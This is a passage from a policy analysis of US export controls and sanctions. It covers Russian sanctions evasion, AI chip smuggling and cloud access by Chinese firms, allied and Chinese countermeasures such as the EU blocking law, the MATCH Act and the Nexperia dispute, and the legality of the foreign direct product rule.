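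*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) used Russian customs records and found that imports of sanctioned products from the countries that had banned them fell by 55 per cent. That figure excludes what Russia bought elsewhere instead. *Monitoring the Impact of Sanctions on the Russian Economy* (Astrov, Teti and colleagues, 2024) looked at replacements and found that in 2023 Russia obtained between 60 and 170 per cent of its 2021 level of high-priority goods, often of lower quality.

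This is discouraging for the FDPR. Exporters in Germany or Japan stopped because their own governments told them to. The FDPR was meant to stop firms in places such as China and Turkey, but their sales held up or grew. The rule could not reach all of those sales, since some goods contain no relevant US technology. *Export Controls and Technology Transfer* (Ribakova, 2025) traces the supply chains of about $10 billion of the $12.5 billion in high-priority goods that Russia imported in 2023. Chinese companies had made 49 per cent of them in China. Western companies had made another 16 per cent in Chinese factories, and 18 per cent outside China that were then shipped or sold from China. Ribakova counts 42 per cent of the imports as violating or circumventing Western export controls.

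Turkey does not produce chips, but it became one of the main exporters of them to Russia in 2022 and 2023. The United States then sanctioned dozens of intermediaries in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, India and elsewhere. CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem* finds that Turkish exports of sensitive goods fell through 2023 and 2024, while sales from India and later other countries rose. Total sales through intermediaries fell, though the timing of the decline only loosely matched that of particular sanctions.

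Evasion was also expensive for Russia. Prices of export-controlled Chinese goods sold to Russia rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for similar goods sold elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). Charter97 (2025) reports that the value of Russia's bearing imports from China rose by 76 per cent while the volume fell by 13 per cent, so the price doubled.

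Dollar figures therefore make Russia's recovery look better than it was. The 14 countries' sales of sanctioned technology rose by a third in value between 2021 and 2023. If all their prices had risen by 87 per cent, the quantity sold would have fallen by almost 30 per cent. This estimate is rough because the price figure covers only China and runs to 2024.

### The threat to Russia's banks abroad

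The December 2023 order worked faster. Chinese banks lengthened their checks and returned payments for electronics, machine parts and other goods, and in March 2024 China's exports to Russia fell by 16 per cent, according to Ribakova. That spring, many banks, including ICBC, stopped accepting payments from Russian firms even in yuan, according to media reports cited in BOFIT's *Weekly Review 20/2024* (2024). ICBC is probably too large for Washington to cut off, but Russia accounts for only 4 per cent of China's trade, so the bank had too little to gain there to justify even a small risk.

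Small Chinese banks with no other international business took over some of the payments, much as Kunlun had done for Iran. Russian buyers also paid through VTB's branch in China, through Central Asia, or by barter.

The overall effect was modest and short-lived. China's exports to Russia were down about 1 per cent in the first half of 2024. Russia's imports from all countries were about 8 per cent lower in the first eight months than a year earlier, according to OSW's *Russia's weak spot* (2024). In September, nine months after the order, China's exports to Russia reached a monthly record, partly because sellers were rushing in cars before Russia raised its import duties. China also kept selling Russia high-priority goods, worth $1.9 billion in the first half of 2025, according to SCEEUS's *Despite falling oil and car shipments dragging down headline trade figures*.

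It is uncertain how much of the dip in imports the banks caused. Korhonen and Simola's data end in the month of the order, so most of the evidence is before-and-after comparisons without a control group. Re:Russia (2024) found that imports largely followed the rouble, but also blamed payment difficulties. Astrov and colleagues note that the rouble had strengthened in real terms since late 2023 and that demand in Russia was strong. Both should have raised imports, so payment problems are the likelier cause.

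Using data on individual customs transactions, Jiao and Wei found in *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade* that financial sanctions reduced Russia's trade with non-Western countries, whereas Western trade bans did not. However, the financial sanctions they studied were the removal of Russian banks from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, and the departure of Western banks from Russia. They did not test the threat of sanctions on third-country banks. China's exports to Russia fell by only about 4.6 per cent after the first banks were removed from SWIFT, and payment in yuan weakened the sanctions further.

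### AI chips that reach Chinese companies

Smuggled chips don't appear in customs statistics, so estimates of their number vary widely. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in June 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Prosecutors have found far fewer. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes three cases from 2025:

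- In Operation Gatekeeper, the Justice Department accused a network of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. The network allegedly used front buyers, relabelled the chips in US warehouses and declared them as "adapters".
- Four people allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no role in the chip industry, and produced fake contracts for customers in Malaysia and Thailand.
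- Two people allegedly sent chips through Singapore and Malaysia using ALX Solutions, a California company formed 20 days after BIS began to require licences for them.

At roughly $30,000 a chip, the Gatekeeper shipments would come to about 5,000 chips, less than 4 per cent of the median estimate for 2024 alone. Congress has since raised BIS's budget by 23 per cent for fiscal year 2026 and reserved several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement.

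Some Chinese companies could get chips without smuggling by ordering them openly through subsidiaries abroad. For a year, until BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026, suppliers were unsure whether the 2023 licence requirement still applied to such orders. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, says that orders from Southeast Asia surged during that period, but that nobody knows how many chips went to Chinese firms. The brief traces the requirement to the AI Diffusion Rule, but the requirement predates that rule, so the gap was more in enforcement than in the law.

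Banks tend to refuse business when sanctions are unclear, because they would be risking their dollar accounts for a small fee. If FDD is right about the sales, chip sellers went ahead under an unclear rule. For them, a doubtful order may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Chinese companies can also rent computing power. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, call the cloud a "path of least resistance" and note reports of Chinese users using intermediaries to hide their identities. A customer can split its work across several data centres. Ten unlinked data centres, each just under the threshold in the November 2026 rule, could together rent out about 7,600 H100s, though training one model across separate sites is difficult.

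That rule may still hurt Chinese labs. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas data centres. Tang and Tran had warned in February that tighter cloud rules could push companies back towards buying chips, including smuggled ones. Lawful purchases could meet some of that demand. BIS began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, and some researchers estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy almost a million of them.

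### Why payments are easier to trace than chips

A refinery that buys Iranian oil has to pay for every cargo, and each payment gives a bank another chance to detect the trade. Banks also have staff, software and regulators for this purpose. An AI chip, by contrast, needs to cross a border only once, perhaps mislabelled as an adapter, and can then run for years.

Buyers also have to pay for diverted chips. In the Gatekeeper case, one defendant who pleaded guilty had received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. The Janford defendants allegedly received nearly $4 million from China, and ALX about $1 million from a Chinese company that did not appear as a recipient of the chips. Vlasyuk, a legal researcher at the Kyiv School of Economics, has proposed that banks help monitor trade in controlled goods and block illicit payments.

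BIS took a step in that direction in October 2024, when it issued guidance asking banks to check customers against its lists, review their transactions for signs of export violations and screen some cross-border payments before completing them. Morrison Foerster advises banks to look for new companies that suddenly make large payments and payers who do not match the buyer on the shipping documents. ALX would have raised suspicion on both counts. But payment messages often give only the parties and the amount, not the goods. A bank can automatically recognise a name on the SDN list, but it cannot tell from a transfer to a computer dealer whether the servers contain H100s or where they will end up.

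Renting out computing power is easier to supervise than selling chips, because the provider measures use to bill for it and can cut off a customer. In that respect, a cloud company is more like a bank than a chip distributor, though its customers can also hide their identity by using intermediaries.

Location checks would allow a chip to be observed repeatedly after its sale. Nvidia has developed software that can report which country a chip is in. The software appears to work only on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, and Nvidia says it cannot be used to disable a chip. Members of a working group convened by Tang and Tran's institute put the accuracy of early versions at a few hundred miles, which might distinguish Malaysia from China but not northern Vietnam from southern China. The group thought the main benefit would be helping officials decide which chips to investigate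 first, such as those that appear in an unexpected country or stop reporting.

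## How allies and China respond

Foreign companies that sell to a target of US controls also answer to their own governments, which can order them to defy those controls. In 1982 several European governments gave such orders, and the United States withdrew its controls within five months.

### The Siberian pipeline

European companies were supplying compressors and turbines, much of the equipment based on American designs, for a pipeline that would bring Soviet gas to Western Europe. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying the project. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms working under American licences. The licensees were in much the same position as foreign chipmakers under the FDPR, since their only link to the United States was the technology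 they used.

Britain forbade four companies to comply with the American ban. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver compressors it had already built. The Commerce Department responded by cutting Dresser France and other suppliers off from American goods. In September a court in The Hague ruled that the United States had no jurisdiction over Sensor Nederland's sale of seismic equipment for use in the Soviet Union, and ordered the company, which belonged to a Houston firm, to deliver it. Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November.

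The orders to deliver gave the companies an excuse, and Washington could punish them only by damaging the industries of its own allies.

### Europe's defence against the Iran sanctions

In 2018 the EU responded to US sanctions on Iran with a general law instead of orders to particular firms. Its 1996 blocking law forbids firms to obey certain foreign measures, and originally covered US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. In August 2018 the European Commission added the Iran sanctions that Trump was restoring. EU companies then needed the Commission's permission to comply with them, and could sue for losses that others caused by applying them. Member states set the penalties, which go up to €500,000 in Germany. The law did little to stop European companies from leaving Iran. Even SWIFT, which is Belgian, disconnected Iranian banks that November.

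France, Germany and Britain set up a payment channel, INSTEX, in January 2019. It matched trades so that no money had to enter or leave Iran. For example, a German importer of Iranian pistachios would pay a French company that had sold medicine to Iran, while the Iranian buyer of the medicine paid the pistachio grower. INSTEX completed one transaction, a delivery of medical goods worth about €500,000, in March 2020. Its European shareholders closed it in March 2023 and blamed Iran for obstructing it. The channel could hide a payment from American banks, but an exporter with US customers still risked Treasury sanctions.

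The leading case on the blocking law arose in November 2018, when Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli's Hamburg branch, days after OFAC had put the Iranian bank on the SDN list. In December 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the blocking law binds firms even without an order from a US authority. A firm may end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying US sanctions, it must prove that it had another motive. But before annulling a cancellation, a national judge must consider whether doing so would cause the firm disproportionate losses, and whether the firm had asked the Commission for an exemption.

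A blocking law adds the expected penalty at home to the earlier formula. If q is the chance of that penalty and B is its size, a firm leaves when p × A is greater than V + q × B. Bank Melli's contracts brought in about €24,000 a year. Deutsche Telekom, the parent company, earned roughly half its revenue in the United States, or more than €36 billion a year. Even if a €500,000 fine had been certain, a chance of about one in 70,000 of losing that US revenue would have justified cancelling the contracts.

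### Bargaining over chipmaking equipment

The Netherlands and Japan have more leverage in disputes over chip controls than Europe had in the dispute over Iran sanctions. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other essential equipment. If Washington had restricted only American equipment makers, China could have bought more from their foreign competitors.

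Washington began by negotiating. In 2019, under heavy US pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). In early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict some older equipment too. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* explains that allies generally have no equivalent of the FDPR or the Entity List. The main international agreement on dual-use goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement, needs unanimity among members that include Russia, and adding an item can take three years. The Netherlands instead used an EU law that lets member states impose their own controls for public security, and Japan used a 1949 trade law to require licences for 23 types of equipment.

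CSIS concludes that gaps between American and allied controls come partly from weak enforcement and a lack of will, as well as from a lack of legal powers. It also found that no ally had publicly restricted sales to Chinese AI and chip companies by name, as the United States does. Taiwan later did so in June 2025, when it added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its own list.

In July 2024 the press reported that US officials had threatened to apply the FDPR to ASML and Tokyo Electron. That September the Netherlands took over licensing for two ASML models that Washington had been controlling directly. When BIS issued its FDPR for chipmaking equipment in December, it exempted more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, on the ground that they had comparable controls or could adopt them. The exemption was valuable because a machine could fall under the rule if it contained a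 single chip made with American equipment, and CSIS says effectively every chip is made with such equipment.

### Countries that only buy chips

Most countries make no essential equipment and can bargain mainly as customers. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let 18 close partners buy AI chips fairly freely and capped sales to most other countries. The 18 included ten EU members but left out the other 17, including Poland. The European Commission immediately objected that the whole EU should be able to buy without limits. When the Trump administration dropped the rule that May, BIS said it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia and Oracle had also lobbied against the rule, so the protests may not have been decisive.

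The November 2026 rule again singles out countries, adding licence requirements for advanced chips sent to or within Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for the choice (Bureaucracy Times, *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain*, 2026). Singapore and Malaysia had already taken some action. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and that July Malaysia began to require permits for exports of American AI chips. Neither country was exempted as a result, which gives other governments less reason to take similar steps.

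### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill that Congress may soon pass, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allied suppliers 150 days to adopt the American limits on selling chipmaking tools to China and servicing those already there. BIS would have to impose US controls on the equipment of any country that missed the deadline, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

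Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed, though Congress has yet to vote on the package. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators had softened this to a requirement for US permission.

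Most of the machines at issue are deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones, an older type than EUV. More than 300 are running in Chinese factories, according to IO+. Chinese engineers use them to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend processors, by exposing each wafer several times. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its sales this year to come from China, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). ASML's finance chief has argued that the bill would make Chinese competitors develop their own tools faster.

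The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He objected that the MATCH Act covers technology that cannot make AI chips, and promised to keep fighting it even if Congress adopts it, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). An order to deliver, as in 1982, would be risky for ASML because it makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. Reiners (2026) notes in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that the president may choose not to enforce the toughest provisions, but expects China to retaliate against the Netherlands if he does.

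### Nexperia

China had already retaliated against the Netherlands in 2025, over Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. BIS had put Nexperia's owner, the Chinese group Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to take a veto over Nexperia's main decisions. In early October an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under outside management.

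On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. About 70 per cent of the company's shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers warned of shortages, and Honda cut production. China began to grant exemptions in November. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in force.

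China blamed American pressure for the Dutch action. It could point to the timing and to court papers showing that US officials had told Dutch diplomats in June that Zhang would probably have to go before Nexperia could get an exemption. Karremans denied acting for Washington and said Zhang was moving the company's technology and production to China. Nexperia's managers had also complained to the court that Zhang made the company order far more wafers than it needed from a factory he owned, so they had reason to want him out whatever BIS did. The American rule probably made his removal more urgent, but it was not the only reason for it.

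The dispute over Nexperia's ownership continues. A Chinese court froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of the company's assets (AsiaOne, *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case*, 2026). In November 2026 the Amsterdam court put new restrictions on Wingtech, and the officials it had appointed began looking for investors (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Nexperia's Chinese arm has found other wafer suppliers and restarted the Dongguan plant.

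### China's countermeasures

China adopted its own blocking rules in January 2021 and an Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law that June. It issued its first order under the blocking rules only on 2 May 2026, eight days after Washington sanctioned the Hengli refinery. The order forbids compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries. It binds Chinese companies and foreign companies' subsidiaries in China, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). A bank in China now risks breaking Chinese law if it drops one of these refineries because OFAC listed it, and risks losing its correspondent accounts if it keeps the refinery as a customer.

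Two regulations of April 2026 go further. One lets the government fine those who apply improper foreign measures, limit their trade in services and data, and ban them from entering or leaving China, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*. The other restricts gathering information about Chinese supply chains, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026*. That could obstruct the checks on owners and end users that BIS expects chip suppliers to make. In the formula, B could now be a firm's whole Chinese business, compared with €500,000 in Germany. The size of q remains unclear after a single order.

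China has also copied the FDPR, though its commerce ministry objects to secondary sanctions on third countries and did so again in September 2026, according to *China opposes 'secondary sanctions,' urges US to maintain stable trade ties* (张, 2026). In October 2025 the ministry announced that foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value, or if manufacturers had used certain Chinese rare-earth technology to make them. It would review licence applications for advanced chips case by case. A month later China suspended the rule until 10 November 2026, as part of the truce in which BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule. BIS has since extended its suspension, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats as a reprieve for the truce.

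China has a narrower control in force. In June 2026 it put ten American organisations, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials, on an export control list. The listing bars people in any country from transferring dual-use goods of Chinese origin to them (Tao and Qi, 2026, *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*).

In the longer term, China is trying to do without American suppliers, though it had wanted its own chip industry long before 2020. Reuters reported in late 2025 that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres and was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies. Reuters also reported that China had a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet made a working chip. Each American tool that a factory replaces makes its chips less likely to meet the FDPR's input test.

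### The dispute over legality

International law generally lets a state regulate conduct on its territory, conduct by its nationals, and conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. Under the "protective principle", it can also act against foreigners abroad who threaten its security, for instance by spying or forging its currency. The United States relies mainly on this principle to regulate a Taiwanese company's sale of a chip to a Chinese one.

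The case against the FDPR is strongest for the Entity List version, which has no output test and so covers goods BIS has never considered dangerous. Many of the listed buyers also do ordinary commercial business. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for rare earths, which suggests it was protecting its bargaining position as well as its security. In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that states may define their own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith and may not relabel trade interests as security. In 1982, the Hague court in the Sensor case rejected the protective principle as a justification for the pipeline ban, and the European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality.

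Defenders can reply that nobody has to buy American tools, and that the United States may attach conditions to their use because it could have refused to export them at all. They can also justify restricting buyers instead of products. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit the 2022 limits, and a company such as Huawei can combine unrestricted parts into a system that the rules would have covered. The main world trade agreement allows a state "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain fields, and tribunals rarely second-guess that judgement.

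The argument from consent applies well to a factory that buys a machine today. It applies less well to Seagate, whose coating machines had gone to Singapore lawfully before BIS used them to claim jurisdiction over the disks. The American link is most convincing for a chip like the H100, because an American company designed it and the chip itself is the product BIS wants to control.

The FDPR's closer connection to the United States does not always make it easier to defend than secondary sanctions. When the Treasury closes a foreign bank's correspondent account, it orders only American banks to act, and international law does not generally oblige a country to open its banks to foreigners. Under the FDPR, the foreign sale is itself an offence for which BIS can fine the seller, so the United States claims more authority over what foreigners do.

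European governments have resisted the Iran sanctions more formally than the chip controls. The 2018 version of the EU's blocking law covers US sanctions on Cuba and Iran but not the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so a European company can legally comply with the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). The most likely reason is that many of these governments share some US concerns about advanced chips in China, whereas in 2018 they wanted trade with Iran to continue.
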